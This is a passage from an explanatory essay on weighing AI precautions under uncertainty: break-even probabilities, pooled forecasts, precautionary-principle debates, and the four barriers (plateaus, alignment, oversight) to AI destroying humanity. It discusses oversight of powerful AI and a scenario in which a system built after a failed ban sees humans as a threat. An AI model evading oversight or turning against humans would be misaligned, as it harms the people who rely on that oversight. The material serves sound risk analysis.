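These figures compare each measure with doing nothing. If the developer has already added the safeguard, the delay can halve only the remaining risk, and its break-even probability rises to 0.2%. If the developer has added both the safeguard and the delay, the break-even probability for the halt is 40%. So anyone who argues for a drastic measure should say which milder ones they assume the developer has already taken.

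Readers can also use the formula to infer the assumptions behind a decision. A developer that refuses the $5 million safeguard is acting as if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000, unless it disputes one of the other numbers. A campaigner who wants the halt is acting as if the chance is above 10%, or as if an attack would do much more than $100 billion in harm.

### Changing the other numbers

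A sensitivity analysis varies an argument's inputs within their plausible ranges to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the attack would start an epidemic that kills a million people instead of 10,000. At the same $10 million per death, the loss is $10 trillion.

| Measure | Break-even if the loss is $100 billion | Worth it between 0.02% and 5%? | Break-even if the loss is $10 trillion | Worth it between 0.02% and 5%? |
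|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, $5 million | 0.01% | Always | 0.0001% | Always |
| Delay, $50 million | 0.1% | Depends on the probability | 0.001% | Always |
| Halt, $5 billion | 10% | Never | 0.1% | Depends on the probability |

The larger loss justifies the delay and makes the halt debatable again. Two people could agree on the probability of an attack and on the whole example argument, yet disagree about halting because one imagines an attack on a town and the other imagines a pandemic. Both would satisfy Premise 2, which only requires that the attack be "catastrophic".

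The value assigned to a life is a moral judgement, and it can affect the conclusion as much as any fact about the model. If each death counted as a loss of $1 million, the attack's 10,000 deaths would be a loss of $10 billion. The break-even probability for the safeguard would rise to 0.1%, so the case for even the cheapest measure would depend on the unknown probability.

The conclusion also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a company would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion in damages, and counts only what it would have to pay. For that company, the safeguard breaks even at a probability of 1%, a hundred times the figure for society as a whole. At any probability in between, the company would save money by leaving out a safeguard that the public should want. Counting other people's losses can also weaken the case for the halt, because its $5 billion cost might include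 the company's lost revenue but not its users' losses.

The share of the risk that a measure removes gets less attention than the other inputs, but a mistake about it distorts the result just as much. If the safeguard stopped only one attack in a hundred, its break-even probability would be 0.5% instead of 0.01%. A halt by one company might remove little of the risk if its competitors carried on. If it removed 1%, its break-even probability would be 5% even with the $10 trillion loss, so it would barely be worthwhile at the top of the range. A measure that increases the risk isn't worthwhile at any probability of the original harm.

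Changing one input at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. If the $5 million safeguard removes only 30% of the risk, or if the loss is only $60 billion, the break-even probability is about 0.017% and the safeguard is still worthwhile throughout the probability range. If both are true, the break-even probability rises to about 0.028%, which is inside the range, so the safeguard is no longer worthwhile at the low end.

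In the formula, a loss twice as large counts as twice as bad. People who think a million deaths are more than a hundred times as bad as 10,000 can use a larger value of *L*. Someone persuaded by the argument from ruin may think no finite value is large enough for human extinction. The break-even probability is then zero, so any precaution that reduces the risk at all is justified under the formula, and it can't help developers decide which ones to take.

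### Four barriers to extinction

The probability is often the product of several steps, each with assumptions of its own. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe four ways this could happen, which work as barriers to disaster:

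- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that would.

Disaster requires all four barriers to fail, so its probability is the product of each barrier's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. It is about 66% if each chance is 90%, and 0.16% if each is 20%.

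The formula is correct even if the barriers depend on one another, because the probability at each step is conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. But it is easy to forget that condition when choosing the numbers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare humanity to someone stranded on an island who could be picked up by a boat from either of two companies. In a commentary on their model, Grossi supposes that the second company would learn about the castaway either from a distress signal or by meeting the first company's boat. If the first company sends no boat, the second is less likely to come, so an estimate of its chance that ignored the first company would be too high.

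### When the barriers depend on one another

Grossi thinks oversight depends partly on alignment, because the best means of controlling a very powerful AI is probably another AI, which would itself have to be aligned. He therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each kind half of oversight's 50% chance of success. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so oversight has a 75% chance of failure. The probability of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but the difference is a third of the new figure, and measured against the original 6.25% the increase is 50%.

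His calculation assumes that the two kinds of oversight don't overlap, so that their chances add up to 50%. It also assumes that the second kind is independent of alignment, meaning that it is just as likely to work when alignment has failed as when it has succeeded. This second assumption is doubtful, because whatever ignorance made alignment fail might also make dangerous systems harder to detect.

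Finally, the correction applies only if the 50% is the chance that oversight works, estimated without knowing whether alignment has succeeded. The original formula uses the chance that oversight works given that the other barriers have failed, so someone who already allowed for those failures in choosing 50% has nothing to correct.

Grossi also says that the first kind of oversight is certain to work if AI is aligned, which doesn't fit his other numbers. In his example, alignment succeeds half the time and oversight works half the time, so this kind would account for all of oversight's successes, and oversight would always fail when alignment fails. The probability of disaster would then be 12.5%. Changing the figure for oversight alone can't raise it any higher, because the probabilities for the other three barriers multiply to 12.5%.

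In a second variation, Grossi treats a ban on powerful AI as a crude form of oversight, and the ban is no longer available if the cultural plateau has failed. He divides the 50% equally among three kinds of oversight. Two are ruled out, which leaves a 16.7% chance of success and a probability of disaster of about 10.4%. The calculation relies on the same assumptions, including that the third kind is independent of both barriers that failed.

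The result also depends on how finely Grossi divides the possibilities. If he had split the remaining kind into two, such as human inspectors and physical off switches, and given all four kinds equal shares, the chance of successful oversight would have gone back up to 25% and the probability of disaster back down to 9.4%, even though nothing about AI had changed. Bertrand's paradox illustrates this problem with the principle of indifference, which Grossi acknowledges in a footnote is controversial.

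### Unknown ways to survive

There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we add them to the model as a fifth barrier with a 50% chance of failing, the probability of disaster halves to about 3.1%. Grossi then supposes that this fifth barrier turns out to be four separate ones, each with a 50% chance of failing, which lowers the probability to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown barriers a number or even a range, and that the same is probably true of the disaster.

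The probability of disaster drops to 0.39% only if each of the four new barriers keeps a 50% chance of failing even when all the others have failed. That is a strong assumption about things nobody has identified. We could instead keep the original judgement that there is a 50% chance that all the unknown ways to survive fail. Each of the four would then have about an 84% chance of failing, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5, and the probability of disaster would stay at 3.1%. Finding that there are four of them is not by itself evidence that they are more likely to save us.

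In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because it leaves out some ways to survive. They are happy to add one suggested by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which many extremely powerful AIs exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. But they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons she might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but she probably won't stay away for a reason that isn't on it.

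The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because we have often seen why people skip parties, but nobody has ever seen a civilisation survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. Still, their answer is more sensible than giving each unknown barrier 50%. If the fifth barrier has only a 20% chance of saving humanity once the others have failed, the probability of disaster falls from 6.25% to 5%. The bound also covers only the danger in the model. According to the reply, competition over AI might lead the United States and China into a nuclear war before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, and leaving out such routes makes the total risk look lower than it is.

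Grossi's figures range from 0.39% to 10.4%, a 27-fold difference that comes entirely from different ways of representing ignorance. A precaution with a break-even probability of 0.1% is worthwhile at every figure in this range, but one with a break-even probability of 5% is worthwhile at 6.25% and not at 3.1%. The decision about the second precaution would therefore depend on whether the estimate includes a barrier that nobody can describe.

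### One survey, two averages

Even when forecasters have put numbers on every step, the method of averaging them can determine the conclusion. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), an entry in an essay contest run by a charitable fund, provides an example. Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 people interested in the dangers of AI, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow split the danger into six steps, adapted from a report by Joe Carlsmith, and asked respondents for the probability of each step given the ones before it. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe, assuming somebody invents AI with general human abilities. When respondents estimated that chance directly, their average was 23.2%.

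Froolow thought that multiplying averages hid the disagreement about each step, so he had a computer pick one person's answer to each of the six questions at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, but around 5% of them were 50% or higher. A single low answer is enough to make a result small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the sixth step cannot raise that figure because a probability cannot be higher than 100%.

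The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. To find the geometric mean of *n* forecasts, we multiply their odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%, about six times as high.

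You are offered a bet on one of two machines, chosen by a fair coin toss. One machine pays out 1% of the time and the other 49%, and you don't know which one you have. A ticket costs $20 and pays $100 if you win.

The arithmetic mean of the two chances is 25%, so the ticket is worth $25 on average, which makes it worth buying at $20. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 1/99 times 49/51, or about 0.099. That corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which would make the ticket worth only $9. But if a thousand people bought tickets, with a new coin toss for each, about 250 of them would win. The thousand buyers would pay $20,000 altogether and collect about $25,000, so the arithmetic mean is the right one for this bet.

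The essay often describes its 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in. If they are, the same test shows that 1.6% can't be the chance to act on. If 5% of those worlds have at least a 50% chance of catastrophe, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance. Froolow accepted that people could argue about whether 1.6% was the fairest figure for a bet, and cared more about the spread of the results.

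### Pooling forecasts

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when several people forecast the same event and we want to combine what they know. It has outperformed the arithmetic mean in large comparisons of pooled forecasts. One reason to prefer it is that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 15.5%. If the second forecaster instead says 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean falls only to about 15%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 6% to 0.7%.

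It should fall that far only if the second forecaster has good evidence for 1 in 10,000 and is not just overconfident. With the geometric mean, a single answer of 0% can reduce the pooled probability to zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Froolow avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%.

The best way to pool forecasts depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share, so no average is right in every case. Suppose two doctors both start by giving a patient a 50% chance of having a disease. Each runs a different, independent test, and each result on its own lowers the chance to 10%. Someone who knows both results should put the chance at about 1.2%, below either doctor's figure. If both doctors had read the same test, the chance would still be 10%.

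Even after pooling the forecasts, we may be unsure how far to trust them. Someone might think that the AI optimists, who put the risk at 1%, and the pessimists, who put it at 49%, are equally likely to be right. That person is in the same position as the gambler with the two machines and should act on 25%.

A separate problem is that Froolow's random mixing of answers assumes a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose an optimist gives each of the six steps a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. The optimist's overall figure is 0.0064% and the pessimist's is 53%, so if the two are equally likely to be right, the average is about 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the arithmetic mean to 2.8%, because most combinations contain several of the optimist's low numbers. Froolow concedes that the method is very sensitive to such relationships.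 In the actual survey, keeping each person's six answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to about 17%.

A measure with a break-even probability of 5% would therefore look wasteful at 1.6% and worthwhile at 9.65% or 17%, although all three figures come from the same 42 people.

### When the range includes the break-even point

A developer may have no good reason to prefer any average. It might only be willing to say that the chance of an attack is between 0.02% and 5%, which is an imprecise probability. This is enough to choose the $5 million safeguard and to reject the $5 billion halt, but the $50 million delay breaks even at 0.1%. These are the expected losses at each end of the range, with the original loss of $100 billion:

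| | If the chance is 0.02% | If the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Delay the release | $60 million | $2.55 billion |

One rule is to calculate each option's expected loss at the worst probability in the range and choose the option with the smaller loss. The worst probability for both options is 5%, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion without the delay and $2.55 billion with it, so the developer delays. This rule is more moderate than plain maximin, which would reject the delay because an attack could still happen afterwards.

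The rule doesn't justify every precaution either. At 5%, the expected loss with the halt would be $7.5 billion, including the cost of the halt, so the developer would still reject it. But the decision depends entirely on the highest estimate. If a single respected expert said 5% and everyone else's estimate was below 0.1%, the rule would still favour the delay. This would give people who want a delay a reason to give extreme estimates.

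Another rule averages the worst and best cases, weighted by how cautious the developer wants to be. If the worst case gets a weight of *w*, delaying is better when *w* × $2.45 billion is greater than (1 − *w*) × $40 million, which is true for any *w* above about 1.6%. With equal weights, the delay is worth about $1.2 billion.

For this decision, choosing the weights amounts to choosing a probability. Equal weights have the same effect as a probability of 2.51%, halfway between 0.02% and 5%. The rule replaces the missing probability with an attitude to caution, which the developer can at least state openly and defend. The choice is also lopsided, since an unnecessary delay would cost the developer at most $40 million, whereas failing to delay could cost it more than 60 times as much. Even the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, about 0.3%, is above the break-even probability.

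Someone can still reasonably reject the delay, but they would need to be more than 98% sure that the chance is 0.02% rather than 5%, if those were the only two possibilities. A person who thinks all the high estimates come from exaggerated stories about AI might well be that sure.

### Learning before deciding

The developer could also learn more before acting. Froolow recommends this for the whole field, arguing that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, since the two cases call for different strategies. This advice is sound whichever average we use. But information is only worth gathering if it could change what somebody does, and we can calculate how much it is worth.

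Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of an attack is 0.02% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average probability is then 0.518%. If the developer has to decide now, it should delay, which gains $209 million on average. If it could find out the true probability for free, it would delay only when that probability was 5%. It would gain $2.45 billion a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $245 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $36 million, the difference between the two averages.

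Information is worth most when delaying and releasing look equally good to the developer. This happens if it gives the high figure a chance of about 1.6%, and perfect information would then be worth about $39 million. At 50%, the developer would delay without the information. Perfect information would then be worth only $20 million, because it would have a 50% chance of avoiding a needless delay that would cost $40 million. For the halt with a loss of $10 trillion, every dollar amount is a hundred times larger, so perfect information could be worth nearly $4 billion.

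Real studies take time, and the model is either on sale or not while they run. Suppose the delay lasts a year and its cost builds up evenly, at $12.5 million a quarter. The developer could start the delay, spend $5 million on a three-month study, and release the model early if the study finds that the risk is low. To be conservative, assume that an early release gets no safety benefit from the three months of waiting. The average results are as follows:

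| Chance that the high figure (5%) is right | Release now | Delay for the full year | Wait three months and study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | −$38 million | −$15 million |
| 1% | $0 | −$15 million | $7 million |
| 10% | $0 | $209 million | $229 million |
| 90% | $0 | $2,201 million | $2,199 million |

Waiting to learn is the best choice when the developer thinks the high figure has between about a 0.7% and an 82% chance of being correct. Below that range, the study is unlikely to find anything that would justify the lost sales. Above that range, the developer is so likely to need the full delay that the study isn't worth its $5 million cost.

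These results assume that the study is always right. If it sometimes clears a dangerous model, the developer releases that model and loses the $2.45 billion benefit of the delay. In the case with a 10% chance of the high figure, the study is worth $20 million more than delaying for the year, so a study that missed more than about 8% of dangerous models would be worth less than the delay. The laboratory trial with novices would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success, so a developer that released a model on the basis of a result like that would do worse than one that delayed without running a study.

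To be useful, a study only has to move the whole range to one side of the break-even point, even if it doesn't produce a precise probability. If new evidence raised the bottom of the range from 0.02% to 0.2%, people's estimates of the danger would still differ by up to a factor of 25, but they could all agree to delay. If it instead lowered the top from 5% to 1%, the range would be much narrower, but the developer would be no closer to a decision that everyone could accept. Before paying for research, the developer should therefore work out which results would change its plans and whether three months of testing could produce them. Experiments on what a model can do may be quick enough, but a study of how many people want to carry out an attack probably isn't.

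## When the precaution carries risks of its own

The precautions in these examples cost money, use computing power and try users' patience. Some precautions also endanger lives. If delaying a model delays a new medicine, patients may die who would have lived. A rule to guard against possible deaths then seems to forbid delaying the model.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". A strong principle, as he defines it, requires regulation whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Every option carries a risk of this kind, so the principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

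Regulation can cause harm by depriving people of benefits. A government that requires long tests of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. For example, a country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Ground-level ozone damages people's health, but there is evidence that it also reduces skin cancer and cataracts, so the precautionary principle seems to require both strict limits on ozone and no limits at all.

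Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of precaution because they look at one danger at a time. They also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so the harms of a new technology trouble them more than the benefits they would miss without it. People could identify the victims of an AI-assisted attack, but not the patients whom an earlier release would have saved.

He does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, which say only that people needn't wait for proof before acting. He calls them truisms but considers them useful, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem.

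The example argument about biological weapons faces the same objection if "cannot rule out" covers bare possibilities. The developer can't rule out that its filters will stop a biologist from finding a vaccine in time, and leaving the filters off is also cheap. The fifth premise therefore implies that the developer should both add the filters and leave them off.

### Peterson's proofs

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) makes a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He argues that precaution conflicts with other rules that any sensible decision maker would accept. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to warrant precaution.

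Peterson's first proof uses a simple precautionary rule under which an option is better if it is less likely to be fatal, and two options are equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two medical AI models each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. One has a 90% chance of curing a disease and a 9% chance of being useless, and the other has the reverse. Under the rule, the models are equally good. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely, so the first model must be better because it is less likely to be useless. A defender of precaution can avoid this contradiction by dropping the second half of the rule and choosing between equally dangerous options by their ordinary benefits.

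The second proof is harder to escape because its precautionary rule demands less. The rule applies only when two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither chance is negligible, and one is sufficiently larger than the other. In that case, people should prefer the safer option. Peterson adds three conditions:

- People can rank all their options consistently.
- They never prefer an option to another that turns out at least as well in all circumstances.
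- If the best outcome becomes less likely and a merely good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the last condition with a pair of gambles:

| | Gain 10 | Gain 5 | Lose 5 | Lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

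Both gambles average zero, so someone who trades gains against losses could consider them equally good. But if losing 10 is fatal and cutting the chance of that loss from 25% to 15% is large enough to matter, the precautionary rule ranks the second gamble higher, which contradicts the judgment that they are equally good. Peterson concludes that we should give up precaution as a rule for choosing between actions.

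Boyer-Kassem replies that the condition about trade-offs contradicts the view of believers in precaution that no ordinary benefit can make up for certain harms. He also objects that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a repair team can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first method could kill the team in only one way, which has a 10% chance, and the second could kill them in eight ways, each with a 5% chance. Under Peterson's rule, the team should choose the second method, although it is four times as likely to kill them. The proofs also require a list of possible outcomes, but nobody anticipated some of the worst ones, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

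In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) answers the point about trade-offs by proving a similar result from much weaker assumptions. There need only be one pair of options where it is acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to be fatal. The precautionary rule forbids every such choice, so it directly contradicts this assumption.

Someone can consistently take the precautionary side, but this is easier for human extinction than for every disaster that kills thousands, as with Aldred's reading of Gardiner's conditions. For example, a government that funds research on dangerous viruses accepts some extra chance of an outbreak to get vaccines.

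Stewart suggests considering trade-offs before precaution. A developer would keep every option that has the best expected value under at least one reasonable probability, then choose the most cautious of those. In the earlier example with a $100 billion loss, immediate release is best at the low end of the probability range and a delay is best at the high end. The halt is never best, so the developer would drop it and choose the delay.

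According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would still keep precaution as a rule about what to believe, under which false alarms are better than missed dangers. A developer could believe after an inconclusive trial that its model helps novices, but it would still have to decide separately whether the benefits of filters outweigh their drawbacks.

### Steel's two tests

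The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that Sunstein's objection defeats careless versions of the principle. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he also rejects some popular replies to it. One reply is to ignore dangers that fall below a minimum standard of evidence, but this doesn't help if the precaution's side effects meet that standard. Per Sandin offers another reply. He argues that giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, so the chance of breeding resistant bacteria doesn't count in that context. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious side effect.

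His own answer has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can justify a measure only if the same version doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the measures that pass this test. If side effects count as costs, efficiency favours measures that do little harm of their own.

If any possible cause of mass death calls for precaution, filters fail the consistency test, because they might block research that would have stopped an epidemic. Filters would pass if precaution instead required experimental evidence that an activity makes mass death more likely. The tests in which people with Claude Opus 4 wrote better plans for acquiring a weapon might meet this standard, but nobody has comparable evidence that filters prevent vaccines from being developed. If filters gave enough protection, they would then be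 preferable to a halt on grounds of efficiency.

Someone could cheat by wording the standard to cover only the harm they care about. If it covered deaths from engineered diseases but not deaths from delayed medicines, almost any restriction on AI would pass. Steel's reply to Sandin applies here too, because it would be arbitrary to leave out deaths when the evidence for them is just as strong.

The consistency test can also reject too much. If an activity and its remedy both meet the standard for precaution, the test rejects the remedy even if it is a hundred times less dangerous than the activity. People would then need a stricter standard that only the greater danger meets, and they would have to compare the two dangers to set it.

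### What a halt to AI development might cause

The most obvious harm from a halt is the loss or delay of benefits. Suppose AI would soon lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. If a halt delayed them by a year, a million people would die whom the treatments would have saved. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the halt would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by at least 1 in 8,000 to be worthwhile. If it were meant only to prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people, it would lead to far more deaths than it prevented, even if the attack were certain.

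This harm is better supported than extinction in one respect, because we know from medicine that people die while waiting for useful treatments, and there is no similar record of AI destroying humanity. But the figure of a million lives is invented, and any serious estimate would depend on what future models can do and how quickly hospitals could use the results. The evidence that the benefit would be large is therefore much weaker than the evidence that there would be some benefit.

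A halt by one company could also give the lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's revised policy on pausing makes an exception for competition. Rivals could plausibly catch up, since they are often only months behind. It is harder to show that they would be less careful, or that a less careful leader would make a catastrophe more likely than a close race between several companies would. Every leading developer can make this argument about the others, and they can't all be the most careful. The argument is also much weaker against a halt that covers the whole industry, although some developers might then work in secret.

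Grossi describes a third possibility, a ban that fails. In his scenario, an alarming accident leads governments to ban research into powerful AI, and funding for AI research in general disappears. Somebody builds a powerful system anyway, more slowly and mostly by letting AI improve itself. By then, methods for controlling AI are out of date, so the system is more dangerous than it would have been without the ban. More speculatively, he suggests the system might learn that humans tried to prevent its existence and conclude that they are a threat.

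Grossi compares this to nuclear power. He suggests that after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, research lost its funding and the world kept using old reactors that are less safe than the ones it might have developed. The comparison makes his mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that the reaction increased the total danger, because building fewer reactors also means fewer can fail. A ban could also exempt safety research, although researchers may be unable to test some control methods without powerful systems.

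The failed ban and the careless competitor, unlike the lost medicines, are bad mainly because powerful AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy therefore can't use Grossi's scenario as a reason against a ban, because taking the scenario seriously means accepting most of the case for worrying about AI.

### How one unknown value can reverse the answer

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 10% without a ban, zero if a ban succeeds, and 15% if a ban fails. If the ban has a 40% chance of success, the overall chance of disaster is 0.6 × 15%, or 9%, so the ban helps slightly. If it has only a 20% chance of success, the overall chance of disaster is 12%, so the ban does harm. The ban lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above one third.

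That point depends on how much damage a failed ban does:

| Chance of disaster after a failed ban | Overall, if the ban has a 20% chance of success | Overall, if it has a 40% chance | Chance of success needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8.8% | 6.6% | 9% |
| 15% | 12% | 9% | 33% |
| 20% | 16% | 12% | 50% |

Nobody has good evidence for either number. Two people could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about the ban because one expects governments to enforce it and the other doesn't. The table also leaves out the benefits of AI that people would lose under a ban. Counting those benefits would raise the chance of success a ban needs to be worthwhile.

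### The argument that safeguards postpone failure

Safeguards might be dangerous even if developers don't halt their work. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. We shouldn't give it to her, because it won't prevent the fall but will help her get higher, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

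They think safety work on AI may be like the chalk. Their argument has three assumptions about AI:

1. A safety failure will happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safeguards increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.

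If we expect safeguards to make things worse, and we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, then we shouldn't add safeguards. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe.

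Optimists reject the first assumption because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires precise control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead, and a lapse would do more damage the later it happened.

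These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. Suppose that without safeguards, AI is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people. With safeguards it may never fail, but if it does, it kills 100,000. If we count only the deaths from that single failure, the safeguards save lives on average only if they have more than a 90% chance of preventing it. So anyone who rejects the argument because failure is uncertain has to be quite confident that the safeguards will prevent it.

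One could instead challenge the second assumption by arguing that we can reduce the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures like this, such as developing an antiviral drug before a known infection. They doubt that such measures can keep up with very powerful AI, because undoing harm is usually harder than causing it and nobody can bring back the dead. The measures might also postpone failures or make their timing less predictable. But Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since the climber could use them to climb and also to slow her fall.

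The most persuasive reply is that a precaution can make the first failure worse and still reduce the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save the village, because the town and the city will be destroyed either way.

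AI safeguards may be similar. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 100,000. If developers would carry on after the early failure, the later one would happen either way, so safeguards that prevented only the early failure would save 10,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues answer that an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and that AI that seems safe might attract more money and bring the final disaster closer. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

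People can also learn from much smaller failures. OpenAI paused some of its training partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody. If accidents like that are enough to change what developers do, developers don't need to leave out safeguards so that people can learn the same lesson from 10,000 deaths.

The third assumption fits some safeguards better than others. A technique that makes a model reliable enough to run power stations may well lead companies to build and trust more powerful models. A filter that blocks questions about weapons does much less to speed up development. If the climber is certain to fall, she should come down while she is four feet up. For AI, that would mean stopping some development early, and Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

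### Why equal ignorance does not make two harms equal

When both a technology and its remedy might cause a disaster, and nobody can give an agreed probability for either, the two risks do not necessarily cancel out, because one may still be clearly more likely than the other. Suppose informed estimates of one harm range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and estimates of the other range from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. The first harm is then at least a thousand times as likely as the second, whichever estimates are used.

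Even if the ranges were the same, one harm could be much larger than the other. A needless year's delay and an engineered pandemic might be equally hard to predict, but the pandemic could be much worse. We can treat two harms as cancelling out only if we have reason to think that probability multiplied by size is about the same for each, and ignorance is not such a reason. Otherwise anyone could block any precaution by inventing a disaster it might cause, much as Thorstad invents endless rival futures.

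### Measures that can be undone

If a developer finds that a filter blocks important research, it can loosen the filter or exempt the researchers, so the harm from the precaution lasts only until somebody notices it. But a developer that publishes its model's weights can't get them back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

This is why much of Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to reversible measures. If the principle covers only irreversible catastrophes, a three-month delay usually passes Steel's consistency test, because the developer can end it. But a measure that can be ended can still have permanent effects. A government can lift a ban in a day, but it can't revive patients who died waiting for a treatment, and it may take years to rebuild research teams that broke up. Somebody also has to check whether the measure is doing harm and be willing to end it.

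The objection is also weaker against measures with a second use. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke recommend precautions that bring some other benefit even if they fail in their main purpose. For example, securing a model's weights protects the company from commercial theft even if no terrorist ever wants the model.

### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed an opposing rule, the proactionary principle. More is a transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use technology to overcome human limits. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under his principle, anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by the available science rather than popular fears, count the opportunities it would destroy, and keep it in proportion to the likely harm.

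Much of this is compatible with Steel's version of precaution, which also requires precautions to be proportionate. The main difference is that More, unlike the Wingspread Statement, places the burden of proof on the people who want the restriction.

Supporters of this approach point out that people often learn what a technology does only by using it. Doctors discovered some blood groups by giving transfusions. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, critics say, American regulators reacted so cautiously that they set the field back by years. These critics say the regulators could have required better safeguards and let the research continue.

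Trial and error works when people can survive the errors. A transfusion that went wrong harmed one patient, and doctors could treat the next one differently. A developer can learn in the same way from users who trick its model into giving bad medical advice. But the developer can't safely wait for an engineered pandemic to find out whether its model helps people start one.

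## One decision or many

The examples so far involve a developer releasing one model. Real developers release several models a year, and a risk that looks negligible in one release can become large across a hundred releases.

Suppose a company takes precautions whenever an activity has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of its releases carries an independent 0.1% chance. No single release triggers the rule. But the chance that 100 releases all pass safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the series has about a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, more than nine times the company's threshold.

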